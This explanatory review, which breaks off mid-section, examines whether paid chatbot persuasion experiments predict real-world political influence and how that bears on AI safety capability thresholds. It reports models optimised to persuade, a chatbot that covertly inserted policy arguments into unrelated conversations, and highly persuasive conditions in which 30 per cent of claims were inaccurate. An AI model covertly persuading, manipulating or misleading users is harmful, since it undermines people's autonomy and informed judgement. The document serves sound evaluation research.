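# Do chatbot persuasion experiments predict real-world influence? External validity and the thresholds used in AI safety evaluations

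## How a chatbot persuasion experiment works and what it can predict

In a chatbot persuasion experiment, people chat by text with an AI system instructed to change their minds, and researchers measure how much their opinions change. Political scientists, psychologists, government institutes and AI companies have run such studies, mostly on political questions like immigration or the minimum wage. The studies report large shifts in opinion, whereas a campaign advertisement seen outside a survey usually changes opinion very little.

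Researchers disagree about what these shifts mean for ordinary life, where people choose what to read, already hold views and hear from the other side. Some think the experiments measure a real and growing ability to persuade. Others think they overstate AI's influence, since few people would have such a conversation unless somebody paid them. A third group suspects they understate it, because a trusted assistant might persuade people more over months than an unfamiliar chatbot does in one short conversation.

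Whether these experiments predict real-world influence matters for safety policy because some AI developers use capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they commit to extra safeguards. A persuasion threshold concerns real-world harm, so applying it requires someone to predict how a model that shifts paid participants' answers by a given number of points on an opinion scale would affect the public. Google DeepMind faces this problem with its Gemini models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments it uses to test them.

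### One experiment, step by step

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a typical procedure to test 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people complete research tasks for pay. Each participant passed a short writing test, read in a consent form that the study might involve talking to an AI, and gave some basic facts about themselves. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a political issue. The participant answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box.

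The researchers then randomly assigned participants to groups. Some talked with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position on the issue, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone answered the same three questions again, and the researchers compared the two groups' averages. If the control group ended at 50 and the other group at 59, for example, the effect of the conversation would be 9 points. The average across conditions in the real study was 9.4. The comparison would work without the first round of questions, but including it makes the estimate more precise because what people thought beforehand accounts for much of what they think afterwards.

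The details vary between teams. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, measured agreement on a five-point scale, then reduced the answers to support or no support. They showed most of their control group a video about something else. In the second of their two experiments, the median conversation had seven turns and was more like a tailored lecture than a debate, with 68 words from the participant and 757 from the chatbot.

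### What randomisation secures

Participants are randomly assigned to talk to the persuader or not, so the two groups are similar in age, party, stubbornness and everything else, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. Any further difference at the end must come from the conversation. Dropouts can bias the comparison if more people quit one group than the other. In the British study, between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent dropped out after assignment, and the main results held when Hackenburg and colleagues used those people's earlier answers in place of the missing ones.

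As the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, randomisation guarantees internal validity, meaning that the analysis is right for the people in the sample. Whether it is also right for a broader population depends on how those people came to be in the sample, which random assignment does not affect.

External validity is the extent to which a result from one sample, setting, treatment and outcome holds for others. In 1963, the methodologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley asked to what "populations, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables" an effect can be generalised, a question quoted in *External Validity* (2015). *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and governance, uses nearly the same four categories. Chatbot experiments differ from ordinary media use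 in all four.

Prolific's users differ from most of the public in that they have signed up to read instructions and finish tasks. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) recruited participants both from Prolific and through advertisements on Meta's social networks. When they compared the transcripts, the Prolific users seemed more willing to talk or easier to persuade.

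The treatment also differs from everyday use, though this difference could make an experiment either overstate or understate real-world influence. In the experiment, participants talk once to an unfamiliar chatbot that openly argues for one side. People use an everyday assistant almost entirely for other things, but it is familiar, they return to it regularly, and it may remember earlier conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, give familiarity and repetition as reasons why a survey experiment might understate the risk.

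The outcome is usually a rating that people give minutes after the last message, rather than a behavior such as voting. The political scientist John Zaller argues that people answer survey questions from whatever considerations are on their minds. His *Basic processes of "attitude change"* (1992) reserves the term "attitude change" for a lasting change in how a person would respond. By that standard, a shift measured immediately combines lasting change with the temporary effect of arguments still fresh in people's minds.

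Finally, participants in the experiment have a single task and hear from only one source. Outside the survey, a political message competes for attention with work, entertainment and other political messages.

These differences may change the size of an effect without changing its direction. It would be surprising if chatbots that argue for a policy moved British survey-takers towards it and everybody else away from it. The size of the shift, nine points, is much more specific to the experiment, which is a problem for setting thresholds because they depend on size.

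### Receiving and accepting

Much of the dispute depends on a distinction in Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) between receiving a message and accepting it. A message changes someone's opinion only if the person does both. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) summarizes what Zaller thought governs each step. Reception depends mainly on political awareness, so people who follow politics receive messages that inattentive people miss, unless a message is very intense. Acceptance depends on whether the message fits the person's values. Zaller added that aware people are better at noticing a misfit, so they resist more. If he was right, the people most likely to receive a message that conflicts with their values are also the least likely to accept it.

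Support for this last claim is mixed. Dobrzynska and Blais tested the model on Canada's 1988 election, which the parties fought over free trade with the United States. Reception was roughly as predicted, with 65 per cent of the most aware third of voters knowing where the parties stood, against 30 per cent of the least aware third. But aware voters relied no more than others on their values when accepting or rejecting the messages. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) conceded several faults in the book but stood by its core model. The distinction between receiving and accepting a message holds either way, because people cannot be persuaded by an argument they never encounter.

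Chen and colleagues brought the distinction to chatbots in their 2025 paper. Nearly all the experiments, they pointed out, estimate acceptance only, because the researchers have bought the reception. A prediction about a population needs both:

*effect on a population = share exposed × effect on those exposed*

The result then needs adjusting for decay, since some of the change fades, and for opposing messages, which may undo some of the rest.

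Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of a country's adults talk to a chatbot that argues for a new tax, and that the conversation moves them by an average of 10 points on a 0–100 scale. The average change across all adults is then 0.05 × 10, or 0.5 points. If 40 per cent of that change lasts until the day of the vote, 0.2 points remain, and if the campaign against the tax cancels half of that, the final effect is 0.1 points, a hundredth of what an experiment would have shown. If half the country had talked to the same chatbot, the final effect would have been 1 point. A standard experiment measures only the model's persuasiveness, although doubling its audience would change the result as much as doubling its persuasiveness.

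The hypothetical 5 per cent may be too high for a campaign that has to find its own audience. Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's networks, offering people a dollar to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9 per cent) made two or more statements to the chatbot.

The terms in this formula are hard to estimate. The second is the effect on the people who would actually be exposed, and they may differ from the participants in an experiment. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax unprompted may be undecided and curious, or may be a partisan looking for arguments to use. Taking off a flat half for opposing messages, as above, is a simplification, because those messages must also reach people and be accepted. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) therefore extends the two-step model to citizens who face two opposing streams of communication.

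### Reading the numbers

Experimenters call the product in the formula the intention-to-treat effect. It is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, including people the message never reached. The effect among those reached, which statisticians call the complier average causal effect, is the estimated effect on people who received the message because of their assignment. The two are nearly equal in a paid conversation, since almost everyone assigned to talk to the chatbot does so, but they differ in the field.

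In an eight-week experiment, for example, Velez and colleagues gave people a chatbot that slipped arguments about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, into conversations on related subjects. The policy came up with only 60 per cent of the people assigned to this chatbot. The intention-to-treat effect was 0.034 standard deviations. If the chatbot did not change the opinions of the other 40 per cent, dividing 0.034 by 0.6 gives an effect of roughly 0.057 standard deviations for those it reached.

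A standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out people's answers are. It lets researchers compare effects across studies that use different scales, because an effect of 1 SD is equally large relative to the ordinary differences between people whether the scale has five points or runs from 0 to 100. In the same experiment, a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly moved opinion by 0.36 SD, or about half a point on the five-point scale.

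Percentage points are easier to misread, because researchers use the phrase for two different things. Hackenburg and colleagues mean points on the 0–100 scale. Velez and colleagues mean the share of people who support a policy. They took one of their questions, counted every neutral answer as opposition, and found that the open conversation raised the share on the chatbot's side by 21 points. One kind of point can't be converted into the other. If everyone moves from 20 to 30 on a 0–100 scale, the average rises by ten points but nobody changes sides. If a fifth of people are just short of the line between neutral and support, a small shift can raise the share of supporters by 20 points while barely changing the average. So when two studies use different measures, a 21-point effect in one and a 9-point effect in the other don't show which chatbot was more persuasive.

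### Persuasion and manipulation

The scales also don't measure how the change came about. Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. In rational persuasion, the benign kind, the persuader is open about the goal, offers facts and reasons, and leaves the other person to weigh them. Manipulation, which includes deception, bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by stirring up guilt or inventing a deadline.

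A large shift in opinion is not by itself evidence that anyone was wronged, because a ten-point move looks the same in the data whether the participant learned something true or came to believe something false. The Google DeepMind team therefore measures both efficacy, which is how far a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour, and propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative techniques. The researchers measure propensity by counting these techniques in the transcripts. They hold that manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, so a model could do badly on propensity without changing anyone's mind.

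### What is forced about forced exposure

Sceptics often say that these experiments rely on "forced exposure", Chen and colleagues' term for requiring participants to watch a video or talk to a chatbot as part of a survey. The term suggests a captive audience, which describes some studies better than others.

Hackenburg and colleagues required only two turns of conversation, and the software stopped participants at ten. Participants were paid a fixed fee, so they earned nothing extra by staying longer, yet their conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers conclude that people found the conversations engaging. This is reasonable, though some participants may have been conscientious about a paid job. Google DeepMind's test required at least five exchanges, so the length of its conversations is much weaker evidence of interest.

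In both studies, the researchers chose the subject and paid for the participants' attention. DeepMind's health experiment let people choose between sleep, digestion and inflammation, but the researchers had written that list. Nobody arrived with a question of their own. "Forced" is therefore a fair description of how people entered these conversations, but a poor explanation of why those in the British study stayed. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would stay as long outside a survey, since they may lack interest in politics or have better things to do.

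## The view that controlled dialogues measure a real and growing capability

The researchers who run the largest of these experiments defend paid conversations as a way to measure how far a model can shift the views of someone who is already listening. They do not assume that such conversations resemble ordinary life. Several of them, including Kobi Hackenburg and Christopher Summerfield, work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Others, such as Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and David Rand, study persuasion at universities.

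The reasoning resembles that behind a drug trial. Researchers testing what a drug does make sure that patients take it, and treat how many people would remember to take it at home as a separate question. Safety evaluators have an extra reason to separate how persuasive a model is from how many people it reaches, since a model's audience can change faster than the model. A company may build it into a popular app, or a campaign may buy access to it, and evaluators who had waited for signs of mass influence would learn of the danger too late.

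Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that effects measured on paid online workers correlate strongly with effects in nationally representative surveys. They infer that even if the absolute size of a shift does not carry over to other people, its relative size probably will, so a model or technique that does better on Prolific should do better elsewhere. This modest claim is useful to a developer who wants to compare this year's model with last year's. But the evidence concerns who takes part, and there is little evidence about the effect of where the conversation happens, because people in a nationally representative survey have also agreed to pay attention.

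### What raised the effect in the British study

The 2025 study was large enough to compare many ways of building and instructing an AI persuader, and it also compared conversation with static text. A 200-word static message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved readers by 6.1 points, and people who talked with the same model moved 2.9 points further. With the later GPT-4.5, the static message moved readers by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. The paper reports the advantage of conversation as 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5, although the point estimates for GPT-4o give about 48 per cent. For both models, the static message had about two-thirds of the chatbot's effect.

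Among models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with 1.8 extra points. Among commercial models, which companies train for conversation in different ways, the researchers found no reliable relation between computing power and persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 11.8 points, ahead of GPT-4.5 (10.5) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), both of which are thought to be considerably larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6. The two versions differ in their post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from a large body of text. In a direct comparison, the newer version led by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

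The researchers then tried post-training models specifically to persuade. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from the first round produced no significant gain. The second method used a separate model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the reader. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the average effect of two open models by 2.3 points, from a base of 7.3. The smaller of them, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points. A developer that tests only its own finished product would therefore learn little about what an outsider could do with a small public model and a stock of old conversations.

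Personalisation, the main public worry after the Cambridge Analytica affair, had a much smaller effect. The researchers gave models the participant's opening score and written reasons, and in some versions also age, gender, party and other details. This added 0.4 points on average, and no personalisation method added more than one point.

The instructions mattered more. A model told simply to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques well regarded by campaigners, arguing from the listener's own moral values and drawing out the listener's views before making a case, did worse than the simple instruction. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who were initially opposed. In these most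 persuasive conditions, fact-checking software rated 30 per cent of the chatbot's claims inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition.

### Elections

The team had picked its first ten British issues partly because public support for them was moderate, which left room for opinions to shift. A presidential election leaves less room. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,306 Americans in the months before the 2024 vote. Each participant named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot also tried to make its candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely to.

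Preferences moved by two to three points on a 0 to 100 scale. When participants were asked how they would vote if the election were held that day, Harris's share rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and Trump's rose by 1.4 among those who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot. These are changes from before the conversation to after it, because the study had no control group that talked to neither chatbot. The comparison between the two chatbots is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to them. Harris's share was 3.1 points higher in the pro-Harris chatbot's group than in the pro-Trump chatbot's group, a gap that combines the effects of both.

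Similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced much larger effects. Among people who had preferred someone else, the share choosing the chatbot's candidate rose by about 10 percentage points. In Massachusetts, shifts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also reached double digits, measured on the 0–100 scale. Lin and colleagues suspect that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that a chatbot could add little. Because nearly the same procedure yielded about 2 points in one election and 10 in others, any figure for a chatbot's persuasiveness needs to specify the subject.

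Vargiu and Nai (2025), communication researchers who had refereed the election paper for *Nature*, put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Even the American chatbots did well by that standard. But Lin and colleagues conceded in their reply to the referees that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the United States.

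*Nature* published the referees' reports with the authors' replies, and several of the objections concern external validity. One referee pointed out that a person who agrees to spend several minutes with a chatbot on a survey site may be more open to new arguments than a distracted or cynical voter. The authors agreed and added a passage saying that getting voters, especially supporters of the other side, to talk to such a chatbot at all would be a major challenge for any campaign.

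Another worry was that a shift from 100 to 98 on a preference scale would not change anyone's vote. The researchers pointed to the question about voting that day, where the answers do show people changing sides. They could not answer the complaint that nobody had measured behaviour because, for ethical reasons, they had told participants about the experiment before election day to avoid affecting how anyone voted.

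Another objection was that the researchers had written their chatbots' instructions with unusual care, so the results might be due to the instructions. To test this, they added a condition in Poland in which the chatbot received no advice on how to persuade. It did 1.8 points worse. The difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a loss of six points. Without the advice, the chatbot told fewer stories but otherwise used much the same tactics. This partly answers Vargiu and Nai, who had asked whether chatbots were polite and factual only because they had been instructed to be.

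The longest disagreement was over whether to correct for the number of tests the authors had run. A referee wanted the correction because some results will look significant by chance if there are enough tests. The authors replied that they had registered their main outcomes in advance, and that a correction changes the significance threshold but not the estimated effect. They were right about the effect, but the referee's point has more force for secondary findings, such as the apparent advantage of discussing policy over personality. The referee accepted the paper only after another revision.

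It is less clear what participants thought they were doing. According to the Nature Asia (2025) press summary, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. But the introduction that Lin and colleagues quoted to the referees described the AI as "neutral and non-judgemental" and the purpose as seeing how humans and AI interact. Participants who believed this introduction were closer to ordinary chatbot users than the label "overt persuasion" suggests.

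### Against a campaign advertisement

Comparing a new chatbot experiment with older experiments on advertisements is risky because the participants and settings differ. Chen and colleagues made this criticism of the election study in their 2026 paper, which reports two experiments with a total of 19,145 participants. In August 2025, they tested advertising and chatbots in the same survey, on whether immigrants living in the United States illegally should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

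The minimum wage comparison is less direct because a technical fault turned the video advertisement into a blank page. The researchers instead used the video's effect from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The resulting effects were 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots. The researchers had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion in the earlier study, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5. This change in results, from the same research group working in similar settings, is among the better evidence that the capability is growing.

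The video's 13.5-point effect matters as much as the chatbots' 20.3. Nobody would call the effects of advertising small if real campaigns could move opinion that far with a minute of film. Part of the gap between the video's effect and those of real advertising exists because opinions on college fees are easier to shift than votes for president, but the survey setting probably also enlarges the effect of anything people watch or read in it. If it enlarges both treatments' effects by the same proportion, the ratio between them, about 1.5 on immigration, will generalize better than either number. However, the ratio does not account for time. A typical conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, which take longer to read than the video takes to watch.

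In November 2025 the same researchers tested newer models, each arguing against the participant's existing view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the position of 18.7 per cent of people, net of the control group, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 (15.6), Google's Gemini 3 (14.7) and xAI's Grok 4 (11.8). The order was the same on both issues. The only refusal was in one conversation where Claude presented both sides instead of arguing for one.

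Grok 4 took part in both experiments, so comparing its scores helps show how much they depend on the model itself. On immigration it scored 18.8 points in August and 12.0 in November, most likely because the task changed. In August every chatbot on that issue argued for the policy, to supporters and opponents alike, whereas in November Grok 4 argued for or against it depending on whom it was trying to convert. It would have exceeded a fixed threshold of, say, 15 points in August but not in November.

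### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally, a harder test than comparing it with a short video. Its four experiments comprised 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

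The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions they thought they could argue best, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. A coaching tool let them talk to the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

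| Persuader | Shift relative to the control group (points on a 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

No individual debater, tournament winner or ordinary worker had an estimated effect above the AI average. The AI also did better than the humans on each of the ten issues. The difference between its 13 points and the 9.4 points in the earlier British study is not a good measure of progress, because the debaters had picked these issues because they seemed winnable, and every AI model used the prompt that had worked best before.

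The unrestricted AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to zero when the researchers held some of the AI models to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and began its reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The restricted conversations did not have fewer turns, so the drop was not simply due to people losing interest and leaving early.

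This partly supports the view that these experiments measure a capability, because a chatbot can produce a long, relevant reply at once, something a person cannot do. But the advantage depends on readers who will get through 294 words at a time, repeatedly, for a median of 14 minutes, and many people do not read messages that long even from friends.

The human persuaders also worked under some handicaps, since they could not paste in prepared text or begin typing until the other person had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may do better in speech or face to face, and that friends or doctors may have an influence that strangers lack. So the result holds for typed conversation between strangers, a setting that suits a language model well.

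The last experiment measured donations. Eighteen canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking to one of them or to Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. People gave 6.6 pence more than the control group after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI. The stake was small and participants had only just received the money, but giving it away is a bigger sacrifice than moving a slider. The donations therefore make it harder to dismiss the attitude results as politeness towards the researchers, although most of the shift in attitudes had faded when the team asked again five to ten months later.

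### Is it the quantity of information?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute their results in both papers to information density, which they measure as the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. In the 2025 study, prompts that produced more claims also produced larger shifts, about 0.3 points per extra claim. Differences in density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in effects across all conditions. In the 2026 study, the number of claims predicted the persuasiveness of both humans and machines, and explained 89 per cent of the variation between 13 groups of persuaders.

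The truth of the claims seemed to matter less than their number. Counting only accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than counting all of them. But when the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information in the 2025 study, its accuracy fell slightly and its persuasiveness did not rise. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people's sense that their partner had lied or invented things was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate. The researchers do not know why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular reader, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

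Such correlations don't show whether the claims cause the persuasion, but two experiments come closer to testing this. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to argue without facts and evidence, and these persuaded people considerably less. But the instructions also ruled out rationality and critical thinking. A referee called them "extremely lobotomizing", and Chen and colleagues likewise suspect that such a ban makes a model worse at everything. The speed and length limits in the debating study are a cleaner test, though they too changed several things at once. Participants felt they learned less from the restricted AI and, to a smaller degree, that it understood them less and was less enjoyable to talk to.

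The number of claims does not fully explain the results of that study. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, so they were more persuasive per claim.

The clearest conflict comes from Chen and colleagues, who copied the information prompt from the 2025 British study word for word and found no overall benefit in either of their experiments. The prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive and OpenAI's models less so. In November 2025, GPT-5 changed the minds of 20.4 per cent of participants when given a plain instruction to persuade, which was the best result of the four models. With the information prompt it changed 11.0 per cent, which was the worst. The researchers also had another model rate the conversations for different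 tactics. Urging the participant to do something, such as sign a petition, was most strongly related to persuasion, while citing sources and numbers had no detectable relation to it.

Some of this disagreement may come from measurement, since Chen and colleagues rated how prominent sources and numbers were on a five-point scale and did not count claims. A chatbot that writes hundreds of words in a conversation may also already supply more facts than most readers can use. Their result still counts against the argument that relative effects carry over from one setting to another. The advantage of the information prompt was one of the most precisely estimated relative effects in the British data, but it did not appear with newer models, American participants and two different issues. The result also means that an evaluator who tries only one prompt can rank the models wrongly, so a capability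 test has to search for the instructions that make each model most persuasive.

### Why pooled estimates look smaller

Reviews that combine many experiments report less striking results. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which found that AI systems were on average no more persuasive than human communicators. In 2025, Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies that compared language models with people. They found no significant average difference in persuasiveness, but results varied considerably between studies.

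These averages compare chatbots with human persuaders, whereas the 9.4 points in the British study come from a comparison with a control group that heard no arguments. If a chatbot and a person each move opinion by eight points, the difference between them is zero even though both are persuasive.

The results with the restricted AI suggest why the comparison with humans varies so much. The AI's lead over the debaters depended on speed and volume, so an experiment that limits each side to one message of the same length should find little difference, while one that lets the AI write as much as it likes should find a large one. The human opponent also matters, since the AI's lead over ordinary Prolific workers was roughly twice its lead over coached debaters. Pooling also mixes older models with newer ones. A pooled average near zero is therefore a poor guide to how a current model would perform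 in open-ended conversation, but it is a good reason not to claim that AI is generally more persuasive than people.

### How much the researchers claim

Two outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* considered the British and election studies sound but drew different lessons about real life. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, listed reasons for caution, including that the British participants were paid and gave informed consent after a briefing, which no campaign would offer. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome thought the studies, if anything, underestimated the effects, because everyday exposure to AI is continuous rather than limited to one brief conversation.

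Hackenburg and colleagues write that perhaps the most important limit on what their results mean in practice is whether people will choose to engage with a chatbot. They note that long, dense conversations may be both the most persuasive and the hardest to get people to have. In their 2026 paper, they add that the number of people who see a message varies far more across digital media than the message's effect on each person, so reach can matter more than persuasiveness for mass persuasion.

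## The view that the experiments overstate influence because attention is scarce

Sceptics about AI persuasion generally accept that chatbots can change the minds of people who listen, but doubt that many people will listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, expects these bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for both good and bad purposes for the foreseeable future.

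Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, denying that success in a study translates into real-world influence. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention to long messages and trust the chatbot by default. He also thinks that people who agree to take part probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. That last point is doubtful, because Prolific users sign up for paid tasks of all kinds, and participants in the British study learned their topic only after agreeing to take part.

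The rest of the case is based on decades of research into news and election campaigns, some of it by Joshua Kalla, a Yale political scientist who also helped run several of the chatbot experiments.

### Why experiments find larger effects than surveys

Psychologists faced the same puzzle in the 1950s. In laboratory experiments, a third to a half of an audience might change their opinion after a talk or a film. Surveys taken during election campaigns found far less change. The best known, on the 1940 presidential race, found that about 5 per cent of voters changed their position. Hovland (1959), in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*, argued that the two kinds of research measured different things and so did not conflict.

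Experimenters had a captive audience, whereas surveys covered people who chose what to read and hear, mostly things they already agreed with. Experimenters also asked for opinions soon after the message. Because they wanted to compare ways of persuading, they picked subjects on which opinions moved easily, while survey researchers studied deeper commitments, such as how people vote. Most chatbot experiments today share these features of the earlier experiments.

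Half a century later, Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, tested the idea by comparing survey experiments with real events. In March 2007, two polling firms showed randomly chosen Americans a short passage saying that the reserves of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, would run out in 2018. On 23 April the programme's trustees published a real warning with the same essential facts, and the news media covered it. Three days later the firms began asking the same survey questions of people who had not read the passage. They repeated the comparison in 2008 with the launch of a new citizenship test.

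The passages increased people's knowledge and changed their attitudes, but the real announcements had no discernible effect on the public as a whole. Only people who had probably seen the news coverage showed an effect, and it was smaller than in the survey experiments and sometimes went in the opposite direction.

People who saw the news changed less than people who read the passage, so inattention doesn't explain the whole gap between the experiment and the real world. Barabas and Jerit found that many people could recall the facts without adjusting their opinions. Some of the remaining gap may be measurement error, since the researchers had to infer from survey answers who had seen the coverage. But the result suggests that forecasts should be lowered to account for people who see a message and don't accept it, as well as for people who never see it. The occasional reversals also weaken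 the usual assumption that an experiment at least gets the direction of an effect right.

Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, randomly assigned people to a field or laboratory experiment. They drew 12,000 registered voters from the area around Tallahassee, Florida, all from households that did not subscribe to the local newspaper. They assigned half to the field experiment, in which 3,000 households received the Sunday paper free for a month and 3,000 did not, and posted everyone in this half a survey in the second week. They offered the other half $30 to come to a university campus, where a randomly chosen group read four prominent political stories from the same newspapers on a screen and then answered the same questions.

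The effects were significantly larger in the laboratory, especially on opinions clearly linked to the stories. In the field, people who never opened the newspaper counted as treated, which lowered the average effect. Laboratory participants also knew that researchers were studying them, had few distractions, and answered within minutes of reading. The gap narrowed when the delay between reading and answering was more similar in the two settings. So part of the gap that seems to come from attention comes from asking people soon after they read, and chatbot experimenters usually ask soon after exposure too.

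Political scientists have also studied what happens when people can turn away. In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson randomly assigned some people to watch partisan cable news and let others switch between the news and entertainment. The programmes had weaker effects on the group with a choice, since many of its members watched something else. In some experiments they first asked people what they would prefer to watch, and those who preferred entertainment tended to react more strongly to partisan news than those who would have chosen it.

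If the same holds for chatbots, paying people to talk about politics inflates the estimate in two ways. It brings in people who would never have had the conversation, and those people may be unusually easy to persuade. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot, unlike a television programme, can answer objections, which may hold the interest of some people who would have changed the channel.

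### What campaigns usually achieve

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Kalla and David Broockman, combines 49 field experiments on American campaigns, including nine of their own. Most tested personal contact or post, such as canvassing, phone calls and leaflets. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Campaigns sometimes changed minds when they contacted voters months before the election and researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect had disappeared by election day. Effects were more common in primaries and ballot measure votes, where voters cannot simply follow their party.

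In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small…* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 experiments that tested 49 advertisements on about 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. An advertisement changed a candidate's rating by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The estimated effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

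These two results, which sceptics often cite together, support different conclusions. Coppock and colleagues showed their advertisements inside a survey, where participants were as captive as those in a chatbot experiment, so inattention had little to do with the small effects. The effects were small because few Americans in 2016 were undecided about Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. Their effect of 0.05 points is a little over one point on a 0–100 scale, while the chatbots that argued for Harris or Trump in 2024 moved preferences by two to three. A chatbot may therefore be about twice as persuasive as an advertisement on the same kind of subject and still change very little in a presidential race, even if everybody talks to it.

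*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on online content of all kinds, argues that reach varies much more than persuasiveness. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Hackenburg and colleagues add that platforms control access to their users through identity checks, and expect these checks to become stricter as AI becomes more powerful.

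### What a conversation costs

The most detailed attempt to estimate the cost of attention is a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, later published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. It combines two survey experiments (10,417 participants in total) with a trial of ways to recruit people into a political conversation with a chatbot.

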